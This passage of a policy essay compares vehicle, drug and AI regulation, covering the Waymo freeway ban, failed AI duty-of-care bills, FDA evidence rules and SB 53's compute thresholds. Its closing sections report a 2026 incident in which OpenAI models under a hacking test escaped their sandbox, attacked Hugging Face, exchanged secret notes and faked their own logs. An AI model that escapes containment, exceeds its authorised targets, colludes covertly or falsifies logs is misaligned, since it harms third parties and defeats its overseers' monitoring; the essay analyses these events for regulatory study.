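Waymo lost access to freeways even faster. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Six days later the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the DMV acted because Waymo's cars had kept driving into work zones despite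 earlier corrective measures, and because one had tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo pointed out that nobody had been hurt in the construction zone and nothing had been hit, but it also stopped freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second such halt in the state in 2026.

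A limit on injuries per mile, of the kind Britain could impose, would have missed this problem. Waymo's cars crash far less than human drivers on average, and the incidents on Highway 101 would have added nothing to its injury count. But a car in a closed lane threatens road workers, and the DMV did not have to wait for one to die. If Waymo's cars are also safer than human drivers on freeways, the ban puts passengers who switch to ordinary taxis in more danger. The DMV did not have to show that the ban would save more people than it endangers.

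These actions look very quick beside the older cases.

| Action | Measured from | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waymo's freeway ban | Cars entering the closure | 6 days |
| Cruise's suspension | The crash | Under 4 weeks |
| Tesla's Autopilot recall | The start of the investigation | More than 2 years |
| Notices about GM's wheels | Nader's letter | Unresolved after more than 6 years |
| Passive restraints in new cars | The rewriting of Standard 208 around 1970 | About 16 years |
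| Antilock brakes on new tractor units | The 1978 court ruling | Almost 19 years |

The comparison makes open standards look a little better than they are. A federal rule binds every maker, while each action in the first four rows reached only one company, and another company's cars might behave the same way. Much of California's speed also came from the permits. NHTSA enforced an equally vague standard against Tesla, but it had to build a case while the cars stayed on sale.

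### Three AI duties that never took effect

Legislators in California, New York and Colorado have tried to put similar wording into AI law, but none of the three duties ever bound a company.

California's SB 1047 reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September 2024. The bill covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon that a model helped to build, or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The first fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. In August, legislators had softened the bill, which originally required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and limited most fines to cases where harm had happened or was imminent.

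Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he mostly criticised the coverage threshold. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law aimed only at the largest could create "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company used a model in a risky setting, so it would have burdened even basic uses of a large one. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. The veto is therefore weak evidence that "reasonable care" was unworkable, though the law he signed a year later, SB 53, relied on company-written rules instead.

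New York's legislature went further in June 2025. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage (Hunton, *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Legislators won some additions to her proposal, and she signed the bill in December on condition that they amend it.

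She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that they removed the prohibition and a yearly independent audit, and cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so that a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million. The prohibition was the only part of the bill that would have required a developer to hold back a dangerous model. The final act takes effect in January 2027.

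Colorado's law came closest to taking effect. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care to avoid discriminating against some groups. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024, and he and other leaders began calling for changes almost at once. Legislators twice failed to agree on any, then postponed the law from February to June 2026. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a working group set up by the governor proposed a replacement in March, which the legislature adopted almost word for word.

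Meanwhile Elon Musk's company xAI had sued, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague, as CFO Dive reports. The attorney general then said he would not enforce the original law while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Polis signed the replacement, which drops the duty of care, on 14 May 2026. The 2024 law will never take effect, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The legislature replaced the law before any court ruled on xAI's claim, and a federal executive order against state AI laws added to the pressure, so the episode does not show whether the wording was too vague to enforce.

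### Can a company obey a standard it cannot measure?

The main argument for open standards is that nobody can write a test for a hazard they haven't thought of. Legislators in 1966 had never seen software steer a car while the driver looked away, but their wording covered it without amendment. AI developers release new models every few months, and some of the models' abilities are discovered only after release, so a fixed list of tests would soon be out of date.

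Carmakers can evidently apply "unreasonable risk" to their own products, since they began 789 vehicle recalls without NHTSA's intervention in 2025. They have repair records, failure rates for similar parts, and half a century of earlier cases. This partly answers the objection from companies that they learn what an open standard requires only when someone accuses them of breaking it.

AI developers have much less guidance. Senators intended "unreasonable" to mean a common-sense weighing of safety against cost. Suppose extra testing costs $2 million and would halve the chance that a model causes a $10 billion disaster. If that chance is one in 1,000, the testing prevents $5 million of expected harm, and skipping it looks careless. If the chance is one in 10,000, the testing prevents only $500,000, and a court might well excuse the developer for skipping it. Nobody can yet estimate these chances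 to within a factor of ten. Courts could instead look at what other careful developers do, as NHTSA did when it compared Tesla with its rivals, but this works badly if the whole industry is careless.

The other common objection is that regulators act too late. The frontal crashes in the Autopilot investigation had killed 14 people before the recall, and the wheels case depended on counting failures. That approach suits a product that fails often and hurts a few people each time, but it would be useless against an AI model whose first serious failure could kill thousands. Regulators can act earlier under open standards, as California did when it restricted Waymo over incidents that hurt nobody. But the DMV could see Waymo's mistakes on a public road, and few outsiders can see what a developer finds when it tests a model. Even for cars, NHTSA relied on compulsory disclosure, and 510 of the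 956 crashes it reviewed came from the reports it ordered companies to file in 2021. Unless AI developers also had to report near misses and alarming test results, a regulator enforcing a duty of reasonable care would usually learn of a danger only after somebody was hurt.

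## Drug law: proof before sale and promises after it

For its first three decades, American drug law let officials act against a medicine only after it had gone on sale, and sometimes only after it had killed people. Congress later required companies to produce evidence before selling a drug and to meet other duties afterward, such as finishing follow-up studies and publishing trial results. One regulator enforces all of these duties on largely the same companies, so drug law is an unusually good test of which demands companies meet.

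### A false cancer cure that broke no law

The US Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned companies from shipping "misbranded" or adulterated medicines between states. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists cure-all claims for worthless remedies among the abuses that led to the act. A company did not have to test a medicine or file anything before selling it, but the label had to state how much alcohol, morphine or cocaine the medicine contained and could not be "false or misleading in any particular".

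A seller named Johnson shipped bottles and tablets from Missouri to Washington as "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer". The labels carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act". The government prosecuted him under that act, alleging that he knew the products did not cure cancer. In *United States v. Johnson* (1911), the US Supreme Court assumed that the labels were false or at least misleading, but ruled 6–3 that he had not broken the act.

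Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that Congress had been aiming at false statements about what a medicine was, not about what it could do. The other kinds of misbranding in the act, such as selling one product under another's name, all concerned identity. Congress had also left misbranding to the government's Bureau of Chemistry, whose staff could analyse a tablet but had no special skill in judging cures. Holmes thought Congress unlikely to have wanted to begin "establishing criteria in regions where opinions are far apart". He left open what would happen if the bottles had held plain water, but his reading protected a seller who filled them with a useless mixture of real ingredients.

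The government had argued that cure-all claims were the main evil of the trade and that experts could easily show they were false. Johnson's lawyers replied that rival schools of medicine disagreed about what any drug could do. They had a point, because doctors in 1911 had no agreed method for testing whether a medicine cured anyone, even though a chemist could establish what it contained.

Congress amended the act in 1912 to cover false and fraudulent claims about cures, and the US Supreme Court upheld the change in *Seven Cases of Eckman's Alterative v. United States* (1916). But the government had to prove that the seller meant to deceive, so someone who sincerely believed in a worthless remedy could go on selling it.

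### The elixir and the safety filing

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting industrial solvent that destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture's flavour and appearance but not whether it was poisonous, and no law required it to. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. Officials had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

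Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required a company to file evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. This was a weak form of premarket approval, because the filing took effect automatically after 60 days unless FDA objected, even if no official had read it. Still, the law gave companies a reason to run basic animal tests, which would have kept the elixir off the market.

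Thalidomide tested the 1938 Act more severely. Doctors in Europe and elsewhere gave the sedative to pregnant women from the late 1950s, and thousands of babies were born with missing or shortened limbs. The American company William S. Merrell applied to sell it in the United States in September 1960. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer handling the application, found the safety evidence inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day clock each time. She was still asking when doctors in Germany connected the drug with the birth defects late in 1961. The United States escaped most of the harm, though Merrell had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as an experimental drug, as the law then allowed.

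The 1938 Act had therefore worked, largely because of one persistent official. Thalidomide was also a failure of safety, and nobody doubted that it worked as a sedative. But the alarm gave Senator Estes Kefauver the votes for a bill he had been promoting since his hearings on the drug industry, and the bill's main new requirement was proof that drugs work. It became law in October 1962 and also ended automatic approval when FDA raised no objection, so a company could sell a new drug only after FDA had approved it.

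### How "substantial evidence" got a pass mark

The 1962 law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug has the effect its maker claims, and defines this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts. The wording is open-ended, much like "unreasonable risk" in vehicle law, but FDA turned it into something close to a safety threshold through regulations, guidance and practice.

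A 1970 regulation set out the requirements for a well-controlled study, including a valid comparison with a control group, a sound way of assigning patients to groups, and precautions against bias. In a typical trial, researchers randomly assign patients to receive either the drug or a dummy pill and then compare the two groups. The groups will differ somewhat by chance even if the drug does nothing. By convention, a trial succeeds only if a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time with a useless drug. Half of those chance differences would favour the dummy pill, so a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing.

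The law refers to "investigations" in the plural, and FDA usually took this to mean two successful trials. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, describe the statistical reason, which is that a useless drug then has to be lucky twice:

0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or about 6 in 10,000, against 250 in 10,000 for a single trial.

How much this matters depends on how many useless drugs companies test. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time.

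| | Working drugs that pass | Useless drugs that pass | Useless share of drugs on sale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One trial | 90 | About 22 | 20% |
| Two trials | 81 | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |

The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs but also rejects nine that work. Critics of the 1962 law object that requiring strict proof makes patients wait years for useful drugs.

None of these numbers is in the statute. The 5% level and the second trial are FDA practice, which makes them easier to change than a crash-test limit written into a regulation. Since 1997 the law has explicitly allowed FDA to approve a drug on one good trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as laboratory work on how the drug acts or results from similar drugs. In February 2026 Makary, then FDA's commissioner, and Prasad, another FDA official, announced that one trial would be the default. Gibson Dunn's *One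 and Done* notes that this changed the agency's policy, not its legal authority. By June Makary had left the agency, and FDA had issued revised draft guidance along the same lines (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

The announcement partly described what FDA was already doing. Stanford researchers found that FDA approved more than two-thirds of its new drugs in 2024 based on a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026). The senior researcher worried that this let products reach patients without independent confirmation.

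Prasad and Makary argue that a second trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years, and that two badly designed trials prove less than one good one. They also think the arithmetic about useless drugs is out of date, because companies now know far more about a drug's effects on the body before they run a large trial. They may be right about many drugs. If 500 of the 1,000 candidates worked, instead of 100, fewer than 3% of the drugs on sale would be useless even with only one trial. But nobody knows the true proportion, and it surely differs between cancer drugs aimed at a known mutation and drugs for depression. Whether laboratory evidence can replace a second trial is also a matter of judgment, so the change makes part of the test more of an open standard again.

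### Reviewing 3,400 drugs already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that had gone on sale since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to initially assess more than 3,400 of them, according to FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*. Manufacturers had promoted these drugs for a total of more than 16,000 uses, according to FDA Law Blog's *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings*, and FDA asked the companies for evidence for those claims. By 1984 the agency had concluded that about 1,050 of the products, or three in ten, were not effective.

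Most of these drugs, unlike Johnson's cancer tablets, came from established companies that had obeyed the 1938 Act. The review is therefore good evidence of what respectable firms sell when the law demands safety but not effectiveness. It probably overstates how many of the drugs were useless, because an effective drug would fail the review if nobody had run a good trial of it, and before 1962 companies had little reason to run one. It also does not show how many useless drugs the effectiveness requirement has since kept off the market, because companies have dropped many of them before applying for approval.

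The review has also been slow. FDA asked companies for their evidence in July 1966 and published one of its final decisions, on tablets combining two kinds of hormone, in May 2026. Five proceedings are still open, including one on amphetamines, and FDA lets companies keep selling the drugs until it decides. Companies had launched even more copies and near-copies without any approval, and the findings applied to those too.

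Non-prescription drugs have a similar history. An expert panel examined 14 studies of oral phenylephrine, a decongestant, most of them funded by its manufacturer. Only a few found any benefit, but the panel judged the drug effective. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* reports that phenylephrine stayed on the market for another 50 years before FDA announced in November 2024 that it planned to end the drug's approval.

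Merrell lost sales when Kelsey delayed thalidomide, but the makers of the older drugs kept selling them while FDA delayed its decisions. A company that asked for a hearing could keep earning money while it waited.

### Studies that companies promise to do later

A trial before approval may include a few thousand patients, so it can miss a side effect that harms one person in 20,000. FDA has therefore long asked companies to do more studies after a drug goes on sale. Until 2007 it relied heavily on postmarketing commitments, which are studies a company agrees to in writing but no law requires. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act, passed that year, let FDA order a study of a serious risk. A company that falls behind schedule on a required study breaks the law unless it can show good cause, and FDA can fine it.

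One would expect companies to finish more of the compulsory studies than the voluntary ones. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports the agency's latest figures, which run to September 2024.

| | Voluntary commitments | Compulsory requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Studies still open | 386 | 1,636 |
| Open studies on schedule | 80% | 70% |
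| Studies agreed or ordered in fiscal 2018 and since fulfilled | 69% | 35% |

The voluntary studies did better on both measures, but this is weak evidence that requiring a study makes it do worse. A company can decline a commitment, so it will tend to accept studies that are cheap or that it wanted to do anyway, which leaves FDA to order the difficult ones. The compulsory group also includes trials in children, as well as trials of emergency treatments that can't start until an emergency, such as a chemical attack, happens.

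The effect of the 2007 powers on drug safety is just as unclear. AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act* summarises a comparison of 560 drugs approved before and after the law. The researchers found no significant overall difference in how long FDA took to first intervene on safety after approval, though some kinds of intervention came earlier.

Companies must send FDA a status report each year for every drug with an outstanding study. Of the 750 reports due in fiscal 2024, FDA did not receive 101 that year, according to its *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*.

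Required studies in children provide the closest evidence of what happens when FDA can't fine companies. Since 2003 FDA has been able to require companies to test certain new drugs in children, but the law bars it from fining those that don't. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, followed 137 such studies, required for drugs approved from 2015 to 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 (47%), and the delayed studies took an average of 2.2 years longer than the others. FDA can send a letter only once a company has missed the final deadline, and it did so for nine studies. Companies later completed two of these, and the other seven were still late a median of four years after the letter. A 2023 bill in Congress that would have allowed fines did not pass.

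The 47% delay rate isn't directly comparable with the 24% for compulsory studies in general that were ordered in fiscal 2018. McGonigle and Bourgeois counted any study that had ever been late, while the 24% includes only studies that were late in September 2024. Trials in children are also harder to recruit for. The power to fine may have helped with the adult studies, but these figures aren't enough to establish that.

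RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) reports that companies completed their follow-up studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs examined. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices*, found hundreds of studies running behind schedule. Both can be true because a study that finishes five years late still counts as complete, although patients took the drug during those years without the study's results.

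### Selling first and confirming later

For some drugs, FDA allows the main proof of benefit to come after approval. Since 1992 it has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Patients who might die within a year get the drug sooner, but they accept a higher chance that it doesn't work.

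Once the drug is on sale, however, the company has little to gain from the trial because it is already selling the drug, and a failed trial could end those sales. Patients may also be reluctant to join a trial that might give them a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the real drug. The health department's inspector general reported in 2022 that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals to date still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of those 104 had trials past their planned completion date.

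Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, shows how long an unproven drug can stay on sale. FDA gave it accelerated approval in 2011, and the confirmatory trial found in 2019 that it did not help. FDA proposed withdrawing the approval in 2020, but the maker contested this, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023.

Congress changed the accelerated approval scheme at the end of 2022. FDA may now require the confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves the drug. Companies must report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, failing to pursue the trial diligently is now an offence, and FDA has a faster procedure for withdrawing approval. Requiring an early start is probably the most useful of these changes, because the company must act while it still needs FDA's approval.

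There is little evidence yet of how well the reform works, since most trials that began after it have not had time to finish. Singh Deo (2026), in *FDA Accelerated Approval Tracker*, describes an FDA list from August on which two of three drugs had passed their original trial deadlines. Three drugs are too few to judge the reform by, and the list does not account for any extensions that companies requested. The European Union's similar scheme also allows long waits. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that for 26 cancer drugs approved there in that period, the last follow-up study was due a median of almost four years after approval.

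Withdrawing a drug remains difficult even when the evidence behind it is in serious doubt. Amgen, which acquired Tavneos in 2022 in a deal worth nearly $4 billion, disclosed in February 2026 that it would keep selling the drug despite FDA's concerns about its safety and trial results. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency then formally proposed withdrawal, arguing that the original developer's staff had manipulated the trial results. Because the drug was already approved, FDA had to make a case for removing it, whereas the same accusation before approval would have kept it off the market.

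### One year to publish the results

The 2007 act also required anyone who runs certain trials, including companies and universities, to post the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website, within a year of collecting the main data. Doctors need the results of failed trials as well as successful ones. If a company runs five trials of a useless drug, there is a 12% chance that at least one will appear to show a benefit, and if the company publishes only that one, the drug will look proven. FDA reviewers see all the trials when a company applies for approval, but doctors and other researchers see only what is public.

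For a decade, people were unsure which trials the law covered. A detailed rule that took effect in 2017 removed most of the confusion, and the first trial results under it were due in January 2018. FDA could fine violators more than $10,000 a day for each trial.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, downloaded the whole register in September 2019 and found 4,209 trials whose results were due. The people responsible had posted results on time for 1,722 of them (41%), late for 964 and not at all for 1,523. The on-time share had not improved since July 2018.

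Companies had about three times the odds of universities and hospitals of posting trial results on time, after allowing for other differences. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of those with the fewest. The US government did worst, posting results on time for 31% of its own trials.

FDA (2026) said in April that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be covered had no results on the site, compared with 36% in the 2019 study. That is a modest improvement for six and a half years, though it may be smaller or larger than it looks because the two counts used somewhat different methods. The agency had just written to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

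Enforcement beyond letters has been rare. Wicks and Clissold (2026, *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*) count 232 preliminary warnings since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021. FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page lists the eight notices, and its column for fines was empty in July 2026. In October FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). European regulators have also begun enforcing their version of the rule (GMJ News 2026, *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules*).

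Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. The lawyers Wicks and Clissold think most failures to report come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist. The much better record of experienced organisations supports their view, since a large company has staff whose job is to file results. But DeVito and colleagues also found that once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, as one would expect if some companies were hiding bad news.

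### Why companies meet some of these duties and not others

| Duty | What the company loses while it is late | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prove that a new drug works before selling it | All sales of the drug | FDA must agree before any sale |
| Voluntary follow-up studies | Nothing | 69% of the fiscal 2018 group fulfilled by September 2024 |
| Compulsory follow-up studies | Nothing, unless FDA acts | 35% of the fiscal 2018 group fulfilled by September 2024 |
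| Studies in children | Nothing, and FDA can't fine | 47% fell behind |
| Posting trial results | Nothing, unless FDA sends a notice | 41% on time in 2019 |

Companies spend tens of millions of dollars per trial to meet the vague standard of "substantial evidence", but most sponsors missed the clear deadline of "within one year". Precise wording therefore does not explain which requirements they meet.

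A deadline has some effect on its own. DeVito and colleagues found that sponsors, especially companies, posted far more results as the due date approached. The median trial reported results at 424 days, only 59 days late. Many sponsors evidently wanted to comply and used the date to organise their work. The deadline had much less effect on those who had already missed it.

Public embarrassment seems to have had less effect than campaigners hoped. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science at Oxford runs a website, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, which lists overdue trials and ranks the organisations responsible. The share of trials reported on time stayed flat during the study, although the ranking may have shamed some of the better-known companies into improving. Patients and investors rarely check whether the results of a three-year-old trial are online.

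Sponsors had little reason to fear a fine. FDA can fine a sponsor only if it fails to correct the problem within 30 days of receiving a formal notice, and it has sent very few notices. A sponsor could therefore miss the deadline, wait for a notice, and post the results within 30 days if one arrived, without being fined. Both the chance of getting caught and the penalty in the deterrence condition were near zero. Nobody can tell from this record whether fines would work, because FDA has not tried them.

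The requirement to prove a drug works before selling it doesn't depend on FDA catching anyone, because the company loses sales until it provides the proof. Companies also did better than universities at posting trial results, which fits this incentive because companies will need FDA's approval for their next drug and many universities won't. But the 12-fold gap between experienced and inexperienced sponsors suggests that administrative capacity matters more.

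Congress could apply the same principle to duties that follow approval by making an approval expire on a fixed date unless the company has finished its follow-up study. The European Union does this in part: its conditional approvals last one year, and the company must apply to renew them. But patients who depend on a drug would lose it if its maker neglected the trial, and a company may reasonably doubt that any regulator would let that happen. FDA can refuse approval more easily than it can withdraw a drug, because few patients rely on a drug before it goes on sale.

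## Numbers in AI law: who is covered and what must be reported

AI statutes use numbers mainly to define which companies they cover, which disasters they concern and how quickly a company must report an incident. Almost none of these numbers limit a measured safety result, as vehicle law does by capping a crash-test dummy's head injury score at 700, so a developer can comply with all of them and still release a dangerous model.

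### Who is covered

The two best-known numbers are thresholds for training compute, the total arithmetic used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk even though it exceeds the threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has many business users.

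California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its compute test ten times higher and adds a revenue test. The archived text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) contains these main numbers:

| Number in SB 53 | What it decides |
| --- | --- |
| More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Who is a frontier developer, which must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each model |
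| More than $500 million in revenue the previous year, including affiliates | Who is a large frontier developer, which must also publish a safety framework and follow it |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident | Which risks count as catastrophic |
| 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | How soon a developer must report a critical safety incident |

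The deadlines are the only numbers that set a pass-or-fail requirement, and they apply to paperwork. New York and Illinois have followed a similar pattern. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes all three states' laws as oversight through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

The 50-person figure, the one that looks most like a safety limit, only determines which risks a developer must assess and report on. A developer doesn't break the law by building a model that could kill 51 people. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", a phrase with no probability attached, and it must come from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The damage must also come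 from a single incident, so 40 separate attacks costing $100 million each would not count as a catastrophe under the statute, even though they would cause $4 billion of harm in total.

### Why legislators chose compute

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to change the law's definitions of who is covered. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training starts that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can check whether the company is covered.

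Training compute is convenient as a legal threshold because companies have to budget for it months ahead and it is a single number. Larger training runs have also generally produced more capable models, so a high threshold covers the strongest models and exempts firms that could never afford to train one.

A developer can estimate compute from its hardware. A typical AI chip from 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a cluster of 20,000 chips would take about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost around $140 million, and 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million.

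The other method starts from the model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens of training text.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computer performs roughly two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve that prediction. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

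Many leading developers publish neither their chip hours nor their token counts, so outsiders have to guess how much compute they used. The laws also differ on which computing counts. SB 53 counts the original training run and any later modification by the developer. The preamble to the EU AI Act also counts the computing used to generate artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention.

### What compute misses

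DeepSeek's V3 took only a third of the EU threshold's compute to train, yet in the company's own tests it roughly matched the leading American models of the time. Developers keep getting more performance from each operation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.3 × 10²⁵ in two years, far below California's threshold, and will fall below the EU's within another year.

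Later-stage training also weakens the test. A developer first trains a model to predict text, then often uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to turn its V3 model into R1, and said this cost $294,000, a small fraction of what V3 had cost. R1 scored 80% on a hard mathematics competition, up from V3's 39%. Both laws count the computing used for reinforcement learning, so a developer that uses a lot of it will see its total rise accordingly. But a round that uses little computing and adds a lot of ability barely changes the total. Neither law counts the computing a model uses after release, although many models do better when they work on a problem for longer.

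Fixed thresholds also become too broad as chips get cheaper. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶. In Schauer's terms, a compute threshold is likely to become both more overinclusive and more underinclusive, because it will cover ordinary models from companies with large budgets and miss strong models from efficient companies.

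### How many companies each test catches

By June 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above the EU threshold, made by perhaps a dozen companies. At least five companies almost certainly pass both of California's tests: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Legislators originally set the revenue test at $100 million. They raised it to $500 million in response to opposition to the bill, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

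Revenue is easier to check than compute, but it is a poor measure of danger. Safe Superintelligence, an AI research company, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained the strongest model, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it wouldn't have to publish a safety framework. A company whose sales rose from $400 million to $2 billion in one year would also not face the stricter duties until the following year.

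Several proposals would replace compute as the test for which companies an AI law covers. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests using a company's spending on AI research and development, with $1 billion a year as a possible threshold. This would cover a rich company with no sales, and the company could not escape by training more efficiently. It would also cover a company that spent the money on many small, harmless models. A law could instead test what a model can do, but a company would then learn whether the law applied only after training, and someone would have to write the tests. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), California still has several choices to make, including which companies to cover.

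### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an incident at OpenAI tested the other kind of number in SB 53, which determines what a company must report. OpenAI was measuring how well its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the company had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, to get an accurate reading. It kept the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no general internet access.

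The models found a flaw in the sandbox, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. According to OpenAI, they reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test, so they broke into its systems. OpenAI had told them to hack within the test but had not told them to attack another company.

Many copies of the models were running at once as agents, programs that carry out tasks with little human direction. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board where they left each other secret notes, and that 700 joined the attack. Some faked parts of their own activity logs. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and that the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

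Hugging Face detected the attack and stopped it without OpenAI's help, then disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out that its own test was responsible and announced this on 21 July. It later let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. Their investigation covered events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked.

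### Why California received no report

On 10 August, legislators asked state officials about the hack. Jonathan Snow, of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives SB 53's incident reports, told them that it "did not meet the threshold". A critical safety incident has four possible forms, which compare with the facts as follows:

| SB 53's definition | What happened |
| --- | --- |
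| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury | Nobody was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm | The damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Agents faked logs during a hacking test |

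The last row is the hardest to dismiss. KQED reported that SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers tests "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. If the exclusion doesn't apply, the duty to report depends on whether the agents showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. SB 53 lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to a catastrophe, so OpenAI had at least an arguable duty to report. An official could still reasonably decide that stealing test answers fell far short of a billion-dollar disaster.

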